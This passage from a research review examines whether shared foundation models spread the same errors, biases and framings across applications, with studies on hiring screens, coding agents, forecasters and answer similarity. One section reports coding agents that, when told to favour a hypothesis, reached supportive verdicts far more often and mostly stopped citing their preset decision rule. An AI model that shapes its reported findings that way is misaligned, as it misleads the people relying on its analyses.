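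| Chen, six models of similar accuracy | 0.80 (1.2) | 0.42 (2.1) |

Sharing a model makes errors more alike, but more than half of the correlation remains when the models are different. The errors of ten applications on ten different models would therefore still be far from independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced it by 6.6% compared with teams made of a single model. No mixture did better than the most accurate model alone.

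Zinner also tested whether changing the model or changing the evidence it receives does more to keep models from failing together. Zinner predicted that changing the evidence would do more, but in two tests changing the model did. Each change of model also changed other parts of the service, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the developer. Shared inputs can still matter in extreme cases. Joint failures became 4.3 times as frequent when Zinner gave the models severely conflicting instructions.

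The figures for one model probably overstate how alike real applications are. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave the same prompt to every copy of a model in a team, but companies that build on the same model write their own instructions and supply their own documents.

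## Does a model's mistake survive in the applications built on it?

Many of a model's mistakes survive in the applications built on it, but not all. Applications built separately on one model fail on the same tasks far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The way each application uses the model also affects which tasks it fails. In one test, five coding tools running the same model had different results on 44% of the tasks.

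### What stands between a model and its user

Suppose a model has learned the wrong maximum dose for a medicine, and a pharmacy builds a chat assistant on it. The table shows what could happen to the mistake at each stage before an answer reaches a customer.

| Stage | Removes the mistake if | Lets it through if | Could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | the examples include the correct dose | the examples never mention the medicine | a wrong dose from a faulty example |
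| Prompt | it tells the assistant to refer dosage questions to a pharmacist | it covers only tone and topic | an instruction to be brief, which drops a warning |
| Retrieved documents | they include the current leaflet and the model follows it | the search misses the leaflet | an old dose from an outdated leaflet |
| Filter | it compares each dose with a medicines database | it is a second model that learned the same wrong dose | a block on correct answers |
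| Human review | a pharmacist reads the answer and knows the dose | the reviewer trusts the model or checks only a sample | the reviewer's own slip |

A newspaper relies mainly on its editors for this, and those at many Dutch websites changed agency copy very little.

### The first test

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They measured outcome homogenization, which is the ratio described earlier (observed joint failures divided by those expected by chance).

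Suppose three systems assess the same 1,000 people and fail 10%, 20% and 25% of them. If the failures were independent, all three would fail 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5% of them, or 5 people. If all three actually fail the same 20 people, homogenization is 20 / 5 = 4. A value of 1 means no more joint failure than chance would produce.

The highest possible value in this example is 20, because the three systems can't jointly fail more people than the best one fails alone. If each system failed half of the people, the maximum would be 4. The measure can therefore rise higher when systems are accurate, which makes it risky to compare systems with very different failure rates. In the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, however, the measure was at most weakly related to accuracy.

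The first experiments tested the effect of shared training data, using public datasets that included German credit records and US census data. Each model predicted something different about a person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models were trained either on the same people's records or each on different people from the same dataset. Sharing records usually made the models fail the same people more often, although some comparisons showed no difference or the reverse. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the effect.

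The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, models had to identify whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models were trained only on these photographs, while others were built on CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and text from the web. The models built on CLIP had fewer joint failures, the opposite of what would be expected if sharing a foundation model caused them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the models built on it from picking up oddities of the celebrity photographs.

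The method of adaptation also affected how homogeneous the failures were. Probing leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its output, while full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Probing led to more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning did, both for CLIP and for RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers adapted to four text classification tasks. But the number of changed parameters did not explain the results, because a third method changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters and led to failures about as homogeneous as those after full fine-tuning.

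The language experiment is weaker evidence than the photograph experiment. It had no models trained from scratch for comparison, and each task used different texts, so the researchers could only compare failure rates between texts grouped by gender. Both experiments used models much smaller than today's, and neither tested prompting, now the usual way to adapt a model.

### Fine-tuning one model for several uses

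Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), of the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, examined fine-tuning more closely in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. They fine-tuned each of eight image models on four tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and classifying satellite pictures, with 2,000 training images and 500 test images per task. They also fine-tuned eight language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on four text-classification tasks, with 300 training examples per category.

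They then checked whether a foundation model that led to many errors on one task also did so on the others. It generally did for images, where models built on VGG16 or VGG19 made fewer errors than those built on ResNet50 or ResNet101 on all four tasks. For text, error rates rose and fell together on two financial tasks and one about emotions, but error rates on sorting news by topic followed the others less closely.

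A weak foundation model can therefore harm many applications, but this doesn't show that they fail on the same inputs. Suppose a change of foundation model raises the error rates of a digit reader and a clothing classifier from 5% to 10% each. Their error rates are correlated even though they never see the same picture. Each correlation is also based on only eight foundation models.

Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Generative AI Governance*. They obtained hiring records from eight US firms for 2014 to 2018 and picked out 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one firm. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on each firm's decisions and checked whether the copies wrongly rejected the same people, counting a rejection as wrong if the firm had actually called the applicant back.

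The eight fine-tuned copies tended to wrongly reject the same people. Simpler models trained from scratch on each firm's data were about as accurate, but their wrongful rejections showed no such correlation. Evidently, something the copies had in common survived their separate fine-tuning. These findings are preliminary, and Krishnan and colleagues don't give the size of the correlation. They also didn't build the eight systems on eight different foundation models, so the overlap could come from something language models share in general.

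Fine-tuning can also make two copies of a model differ by chance. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares two AI judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training. Their shared origin made their errors more alike, but far from identical, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Fine-tuned judges in the same paper were right only about 62% of the time, so many of their errors were probably random.

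For social biases, the fine-tuning data may matter more than the foundation model. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes most of the variation in fine-tuned models' bias to the fine-tuning data, and reports that reducing bias in the original model had little effect. Most earlier studies also found that bias did not carry over. But they mainly tested an older type of language model, and many measured bias in different ways before and after fine-tuning, which could have hidden a connection. If the fine-tuning data is the main source, two companies that fine-tune unrelated models on the same public dataset could end up with the same bias.

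Fine-tuning can also introduce new faults. *DCAS* (2026) tests coding models inside several agent programs, which supply a model with instructions and tools. Two fine-tuned models at first failed completely in one program, Claude Code, because their training had set a text length that conflicted with the program's limit. Another fine-tuned model solved 49.7% of tasks in one program and 20.4% in a second, while the model it came from solved 25.2% and 14.0%. Fine-tuning improved its results in both programs but made them depend much more on which program was used.

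### Changing the prompt or the program around the model

Prompting seems to preserve a model's biases more reliably than fine-tuning does. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested which person four models matched the pronoun to in sentences that mention two occupations. If a model picks the mechanic in 70% of sentences with "he" and 40% of sentences with "she", its bias for that occupation is 30 percentage points. The researchers measured this for 40 occupations, first from the probabilities each model gave to each continuation and then from its answers to a written question.

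The two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. This means the pattern of biases stayed much the same, but their size could still have changed, since the correlation would be 1 even if a prompt halved every bias. In the largest Llama model tested, the average bias fell from 22 points to 10 when the researchers asked a direct question. They also tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups of people.

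Changing the prompt does little to separate errors in programming either. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages with three prompting strategies. They then combined several solutions to each problem by majority vote and compared the improvement with what independent failures would have allowed:

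effectiveness = actual improvement / improvement expected with independent failures

Voting among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 0.44 of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently, which would have brought the share to roughly 0.95. When all the solutions came from one model, the fraction fell below 0.3. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also read the faulty programs and found that solutions failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

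An agent's maker chooses its prompt, the tools the model can use, the order of its steps and the checks it runs. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding agents that all used GPT-4o on 300 real software problems. The best agent solved 147, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Of the 300 problems, 52 were solved by all five agents and 184 by at least one.

All five agents failed on the other 116 problems. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on only 20 to 29 problems, which gives a homogenization of about 4 to 6 on the measure from 2022. Some of the excess must come from problems that were hard for any system. But on 132 problems, some agents failed and others succeeded, even though they all used the same model. On these problems, a company whose agent failed could have succeeded by redesigning the agent without changing the model.

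Newer models are also sensitive to the design of the agents built on them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tests five models in three agent designs on a set of questions for AI assistants. Changing only the design shifted the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 28 percentage points. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that agents with similar accuracy can fail for different reasons, even when they use the same model. The broad type of mistake seems harder to change. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), which combines seven models with three agent designs, misuse of information was the main cause of failure in all 21 combinations.

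### Varied methods and a shared conclusion

A prompt can also change a model's conclusion while barely changing the work behind it. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (using GPT-5.5) each did the whole study 20 times. The paper compares these runs with the work of 20 of the human research teams that had already analysed the same data.

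The agents' methods varied about as much as people's, or more. Claude Code ran 1,058 statistical analyses, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. Alizadeh and colleagues scored the similarity of two analyses by taking all the choices made in either one and calculating the share made in both. Typical pairs scored 0.70 within Codex and about 0.45 within both Claude Code and the human teams. No agent's analysis exactly matched a human one. But an analysis by Claude Code typically resembled one by Codex more (0.55) than either resembled a human team's (0.38 and 0.45). The two rivals' agents therefore shared some habits, such as seldom including Eastern European countries.

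Despite the different methods, most analyses in each of the three groups found no clear effect of immigration, and the agents' estimates were generally close to the human ones. This agreement doesn't prove the estimates right, since nobody knows the true effect. The agents could also search the web, where they may have found earlier answers to the same question.

The researchers then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code had supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs without this instruction, and in 18 with it. The share of its estimates showing a clear negative effect rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is within the margin of error, but it reached its verdicts differently. Ten of its original reports had cited a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis, but only two did so after the instruction. Codex was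 much less affected, with supportive verdicts rising from 3 to 5.

If a company put an instruction like this into a research product built on Claude Code, its customers could receive similar conclusions from analyses that looked independent. Comparing the analyses' methods or numbers would not reveal the problem. However, the experiment covers only one research question and two agents. A milder prompt, which told the agents that they already believed the hypothesis, had no clear effect on either agent's verdicts.

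### When the checker is another model

Many applications use a second model to check the first. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using a checker from a different model family did not make the two models' mistakes less alike. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

The actual overlap in errors was a better guide to the gain. The paper tests six fact-checking arrangements as replacements for a single model acting as judge, using two different judges across the six. The arrangement whose errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced (0.34 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap) gained the most, 10.0 points, while the one with the most overlap (0.65) gained 3.0. Six arrangements and two judges are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests a company should test a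 checker on the main model's known mistakes before relying on it.

### Did human forecasters pick up the models' errors?

People can't correct a model's mistake if they make the same mistake or simply accept the model's answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for both problems on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

Spiro first gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. A forecast's error is its probability minus the outcome, so a 70% forecast for something that didn't happen has an error of 0.7. The models' errors had correlations of 0.82 (GPT-4o and Claude), 0.75 (GPT-4o and Gemini) and 0.74 (Claude and Gemini), an average of 0.77. The three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters under the effective-number formula. All three also overestimated how often events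 would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

This measure exaggerates how much the models have in common, because all forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome. Two people who know nothing and answer about 50% to every question would both be wrong by about −0.5 whenever the event happens and +0.5 whenever it doesn't, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated without any shared bias. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

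The second part of the study asks whether people's forecasts moved towards the models' after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro found 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch, and compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast from before November 2022 with its forecast from February 2023 or later. The crowd did tend to move in the models' direction. But people and models could both have been moving towards the right answer, so Spiro estimated the two influences together:

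change in crowd forecast = constant + a × (outcome − old forecast) + b × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The estimate for b was 0.023, which means that models 10 points above the crowd would move the crowd up by about 0.2 points. The plausible range for b was −0.027 to 0.073, so the true effect could be zero or about three times the estimate. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

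It might also have missed an influence for other reasons. The crowd was much more accurate than the models, so its members had little reason to copy them. The crowd forecast is also a median, which a few copiers would hardly change. Finally, Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, and GPT-4o did not exist in early 2023, so people could only have consulted older models, whose errors may have been different.

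In the third part, Spiro compared where people and models were overconfident across five subjects, including technology and health. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards it was −0.28, the opposite of what would happen if people were adopting the models' biases. Spiro concludes that the models had learned biases people already had. If so, a human reviewer would miss some of a model's errors even if the reviewer didn't trust the model.

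That conclusion is speculative. A correlation across five subjects is very imprecise, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant. Spiro also lists only one set of model biases for both periods, and 199 of the 259 questions came from before ChatGPT. The errors in the earlier human forecasts may therefore match the models' errors better simply because both mostly concern the same events.

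People who use a model may also adopt its wording without adopting its ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that the code people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science website, had become more similar in its literal text, but found no evidence that their approaches had.

### What this implies for finished products

An application is most likely to remove a shared mistake if its developer adds something the model lacks, such as the current medicine leaflet, a test that runs the code or a reviewer who knows the subject. Rewording the prompt adds none of these, and a second model may have the same gap as the first. Fine-tuning may or may not remove the mistake, depending on whether its examples cover it. For example, a pharmacy's assistant could still give the wrong dose after being trained on thousands of polite conversations.

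The experiments with shared models probably don't match the mix of stages in commercial products. None gave each application its own reference documents, although this is a common way to adapt a model and could be the best way to correct a factual mistake. They also studied systems that researchers had built or coding agents taking standard tests, rather than rival companies' finished assistants answering the same customers' questions.

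Hiring is one of the few areas with measurements from real use. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that when people applied for ten positions, hiring algorithms recommended rejecting 4% of them from all ten, more than chance would predict. The finding doesn't show how much of this a shared foundation model would cause. To find that out, researchers would need to know which model each product uses, and companies often don't disclose it.

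## What happens to people judged by many systems that share a model?

When many employers screen applicants with the same model, a person it wrongly rejects will probably be rejected by all of them. Employers who screen independently also make mistakes, but usually about different people, so a person wrongly rejected by one still has a good chance with the next.

A bias that does limited harm in one system can do much more when every system shares it. Suppose a model marks people down for a gap in their employment. If one employer in fifty uses it, someone who spent two years caring for a parent can still try the other forty-nine. If all fifty use it, that person is marked down everywhere they apply. Researchers call it systemic exclusion when every decision-maker in a market rejects the same person. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes shared screening as a bottleneck that people must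 pass to reach many opportunities, and reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same screening service.

### When is an arbitrary rejection wrong?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary rejection usually wrongs nobody. They call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. In their view, managers don't owe it to applicants to pursue the company's interests sensibly. The exceptions are employers who break a promise about their criteria or discriminate by race or sex.

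Creel and Hellman think the case changes when many employers use the same tool. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a model's training data happened to be bad employees, and the model learned to reject everyone who studied there. If most employers used it, Williams graduates would lose access to an important part of life. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale is wrong unless it can be justified, and that arbitrariness matters only because an arbitrary rule can't justify it. Even an accurate tool might not be justified if it excluded people widely enough, since the only argument for it is that it helps employers. So they would rather break up the pattern of exclusion, for instance by adding some randomness to decisions, than try to remove every arbitrary rule.

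A shared model can hold everyone to the same standard and still judge people badly, for example by rejecting every Williams graduate. One could still defend it as more consistent because, with human recruiters, the outcome may depend on who reads the application. But Creel and Hellman point out that treating like cases alike would require a tool that misjudges one applicant to misjudge similar applicants too.

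Hedden and Raghavan's better reply is that a shared model need not leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however employers choose. The person the shared model ranks second loses the first job but gets the next one. Sharing a model changes who the ten are, and Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to think the result is less fair.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that independent employers give more people a chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants are not equally qualified, so fairness may require giving the job to the best one. Even if a fair system would give two applicants chances of 90% and 10%, always choosing the stronger one is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

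They also doubt that sharing must leave the same people unemployed year after year, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Whether sharing excludes a whole group depends on the algorithms available. If each of them ranks some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If none of them does, only a mixture could exclude a whole group, and only by coincidence.

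The argument from a fixed number of jobs is convincing for hiring, but it doesn't extend to goods without a quota. A bank that turns down a sound borrower need not lend the money to anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if everyone above a fixed score gets the good, independent algorithms will accept more people than a shared one. Their argument from merit also works only if the shared model ranks people roughly by merit, and the model that rejects Williams graduates doesn't do that.

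### How two firms can both choose a better algorithm and hire worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that competition can push employers into sharing a model even when sharing it harms them. They considered two firms that each hire one person, in an order decided by chance. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The second firm hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

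In a small example, Ana would be worth 100 to either firm, Ben 60 and Cara 50. A recruiter ranks them correctly 80% of the time, but otherwise ranks Ben first, Cara second and Ana last. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 8% of the time.

If both firms use recruiters, the second firm can benefit from the first one's mistake. When the first recruiter overlooks Ana and the firm hires Ben, the second recruiter will probably notice her. Ana goes without a job only if both recruiters overlook her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both firms use the algorithm, she goes without a job whenever the algorithm overlooks her, which happens 8% of the time. The table shows the average value of one firm's hire.

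| This firm uses | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 79 | 77.2 |
| The algorithm | 82 | 78 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. If the other firm keeps its recruiters, a firm gets 82 with the algorithm and 79 without it. If the other firm adopts the algorithm, it gets 78 with the algorithm and 77.2 without it. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 78 each, although they would have had 79 each if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

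In this example, the paradox occurs only if the algorithm's error rate is between 4% and 10%. Below 4%, both firms are better off sharing it. Above 10%, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiter.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists whenever two conditions hold. One condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on each list is still better, on average, than the second on the same list. This makes an independent ranking more useful to the second firm than the one its rival has already used. The other is that the second firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates available.

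When the first condition fails, sharing may help. Suppose the recruiters' mistake was to rank the weakest candidate first, giving the order Cara, Ana, Ben. Two independent recruiters would hire Cara 36% of the time, because either could make the mistake. Two firms sharing one equally accurate ranking would hire her only 20% of the time. Independent judges are good at finding candidates whom others overlook, but they also give a weak candidate more chances to be hired.

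Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, sharing has no effect of its own, so firms should use the most accurate ranking available. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were so small that firms might never notice them. In one case with three candidates, the firms' hires were worth about 4% less in total, and in one with three firms, the average value fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

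### Who gains and who loses from a shared score

Peng and Garg (2023) find in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that applicants can be better off on average when firms share the same estimates of applicants' ability. They model a large market with more applicants than jobs, in which every firm wants the most able people but sees only a noisy estimate of each person's ability. The firms either share one estimate per applicant or each make their own. Every firm makes offers to all applicants whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

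With a shared score, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who is hired gets their first choice. With independent scores, applicants can choose only among the firms that happened to rate them highly. The number of people hired is the same in both cases because firms set a lower cutoff when they share a score.

When firms share a model, the firms and some of the strongest applicants are worse off. Suppose half the applicants are strong, half are weak, and there are enough jobs for half of all applicants. With a shared score, a strong applicant might have an 80% chance of clearing the cutoff and a weak one 20%. If ten firms judge independently, the cutoff is higher, and a strong applicant might have a 20% chance of clearing it at any one firm and a weak one 1.1%. Over ten attempts, about 89% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones find a job.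 Peng and Garg proved that, as the number of independent firms grows, the market comes close to hiring only the best people, provided very large errors are rare enough. Adding firms that use the same shared score does not reduce its errors.

People who can apply widely also lose an advantage, because extra applications give them extra chances only if firms judge independently. Peng and Garg note that US students who sent 15 or more college applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school, so a shared score could help poorer applicants compete.

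These results assume that the number of jobs is fixed and that all firms want the same qualities. Peng and Garg say they don't address the worry that a shared algorithm could spread racial or social bias across a whole market. A strong applicant from a group that the shared score underrates would stand to lose more than the paper's averages suggest.

### A simulated job market with 20 language models

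Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by having 20 language models from five developers rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They first simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the firms had chosen at random, the expected share would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

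If all 20 firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same 25% of applicants and rejected the other 75%. Using different models prevented most of this exclusion, but far from all of it. Whether the models came from one company or several made comparatively little difference.

Some of the excluded 20% were probably rejected for good reason. All the firms were hiring for the same job, and some résumés must have been a poor fit for it, so careful human recruiters working separately would also have rejected many of the same people. Random selection is a useful baseline for the arithmetic, but sensible employers don't hire at random. Differences in applicants' suitability can make rejections overlap even without a shared model, just as differences in question difficulty can make models' errors overlap.

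Kim and colleagues then simulated a market in which 60 applicants competed for one job at each of 30 firms, so half were always left without a job. As Peng and Garg had predicted, successful applicants got jobs they liked better on average when all the firms used one model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

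The case for using diverse models was weaker for the firms. The researchers rated a smaller set of applicants by hand to judge who deserved a job. The best-rated applicants did worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model, and best when firms used each developer's latest model, even though those models make more similar mistakes than a random selection does. In this market, the latest models' accuracy mattered more than the extra variety of a random selection.

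### Commercial systems that fail the same people

A fixed number of places can't explain shared failures in a service like speech recognition, because misunderstanding one speaker doesn't lead the program to understand another. An earlier study led by Connor Toups looked for such failures in commercial systems from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), it covered nine systems for text, images and speech, with 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed together more often than the researchers' baseline predicted.

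Improving one system did little for the people whom every system failed. When Amazon's sentiment analysis tool became more accurate, it improved mainly on texts that rival systems already classified correctly.

The study also examined 656 images of skin lesions, which three models and two dermatologists had assessed. The models succeeded or failed together more often than the baseline predicted for darker skin, and slightly less often for lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference, so the images of darker skin were probably not just harder for everyone. This result is therefore better evidence of a shared weakness in the models than the overall figures, which could reflect hard cases. But the comparison is small, and the researchers didn't know what data or models the commercial systems were built on, so they couldn't trace the failures to a shared component.

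### Four million real job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real decisions. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how the client's current employees played from how other people played. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider the other 41.8% further. These models were small classifiers, not applications of a foundation model, but they shared a design and much of their data. An applicant's results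 also stayed on file for 330 days, so playing badly on one day could hurt someone's applications to several employers.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have got none. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than expected by chance. The 4% figure for people who applied to ten positions is less certain because it represents only about 21 of 522 people.

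Different companies shared 42 of the models, but few people applied to two companies that used the same one. Most of the excess must therefore have come from different models that judged people similarly.

To see whether rejected applicants would have done better elsewhere, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen people through 495 models. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, so they also simulated people who applied only for jobs connected, through shared applicants, to those they had really chosen. These people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. A recommendation only gets an application to a human recruiter, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is worth much to someone who doesn't then get the job.

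Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was close to the number expected by chance. This suggests that the excess at pymetrics came from having one vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Independent employers who judged ability well would also reject the same real people more often than chance. The pymetrics data include no separate measure of ability, so they can't show how many of these rejections were mistakes.

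### What a bias audit can miss

The pymetrics records also show how combining many employers' results can hide a bias. US regulators check whether a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's and whether the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from applicants recorded as Black. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received about 15% of applications from applicants recorded as Asian.

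Most positions passed, so the same bias did not appear everywhere. Still, 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position that failed. The company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's sample calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers, which could hide the pattern that Bommasani and colleagues found. Checking each position separately would fix that, but an audit of one tool would still not show how many employers use it. The blogger elmerdata points out in *Algorithmic Monoculture* that a tool could pass its audit at every company and still leave the same people without an offer from any of them.

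Measuring systemic exclusion requires following the same applicants across employers. Counting each vendor's customers is not enough, because one vendor's models can differ from each other and rival vendors' models can reject the same people. The workforce reports that large US employers file with the government can't be used either, because they contain only anonymous totals. Screening companies often hold the necessary records but seldom share them with researchers.

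## Can a few models shift values and framings across many applications?

Researchers have not yet measured whether a change in one model's values spreads to the applications that different companies have built on it. They have found that rival models often give similar answers to open-ended requests, that biased writing tools can change their users' opinions, and that several chatbots' answers have changed without notice.

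Value drift is a change over time, unlike a slant that was always there. If most models have always described strikes mainly in terms of the inconvenience to customers, applications built on them will frame strikes alike, but this isn't drift. If an update makes one model's answers favor employers, the applications built on it may all change on the same day. The change may be too slow for users to notice if each generation of models favors employers slightly more than the last.

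### How alike are different models' open-ended answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 answers from each model to each request. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity.

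When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some answers from different models shared exact wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases.

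Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline for judging how similar models' answers are. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some similarity therefore remains after accounting for these shared features, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

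Metaphors about time are the best-known example. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 81% of 750 new answers from 15 models used a river, as did 90% of the answers that Jiang's team shared with them. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

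*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) does include a human comparison. Wenger and Kenett gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models, then compared the people with seven of the models, each from a different developer. The table shows the average distance in meaning between two respondents' answers, where 0 means identical and higher values mean more variety.

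| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Write a chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Name ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but they were much more like each other than people's answers were. Part of this gap between models and people comes from phrasing, since it halved when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for the objects (0.71 for models, 0.85 for people). Five models from Meta's Llama family were hardly more alike than models from different developers (0.441 and 0.445). A company that switched developers to get fresher ideas might therefore gain very little.

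An application's instructions can restore some of the variety. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible, the distance on the first test rose from 0.46 to 0.58, closing about two fifths of the gap with people. But telling them to be bland also raised it slightly, to 0.49. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request for a metaphor cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. The rewording did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

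### Similar content in different styles

Readers may not notice that two applications are giving them the same ideas, because models differ more in style than in content. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 features of their answers, including meaning, wording, length and layout. For each feature, they calculated:

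similarity = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The random distance is measured between answers picked at random from all requests and models. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model's repeated answers do, and 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs. For overall meaning, the distance was 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 between one model's repeated answers, which gives a score of (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91. The score was 0.34 for exact wording and only about 0.1 for the way answers open and close.

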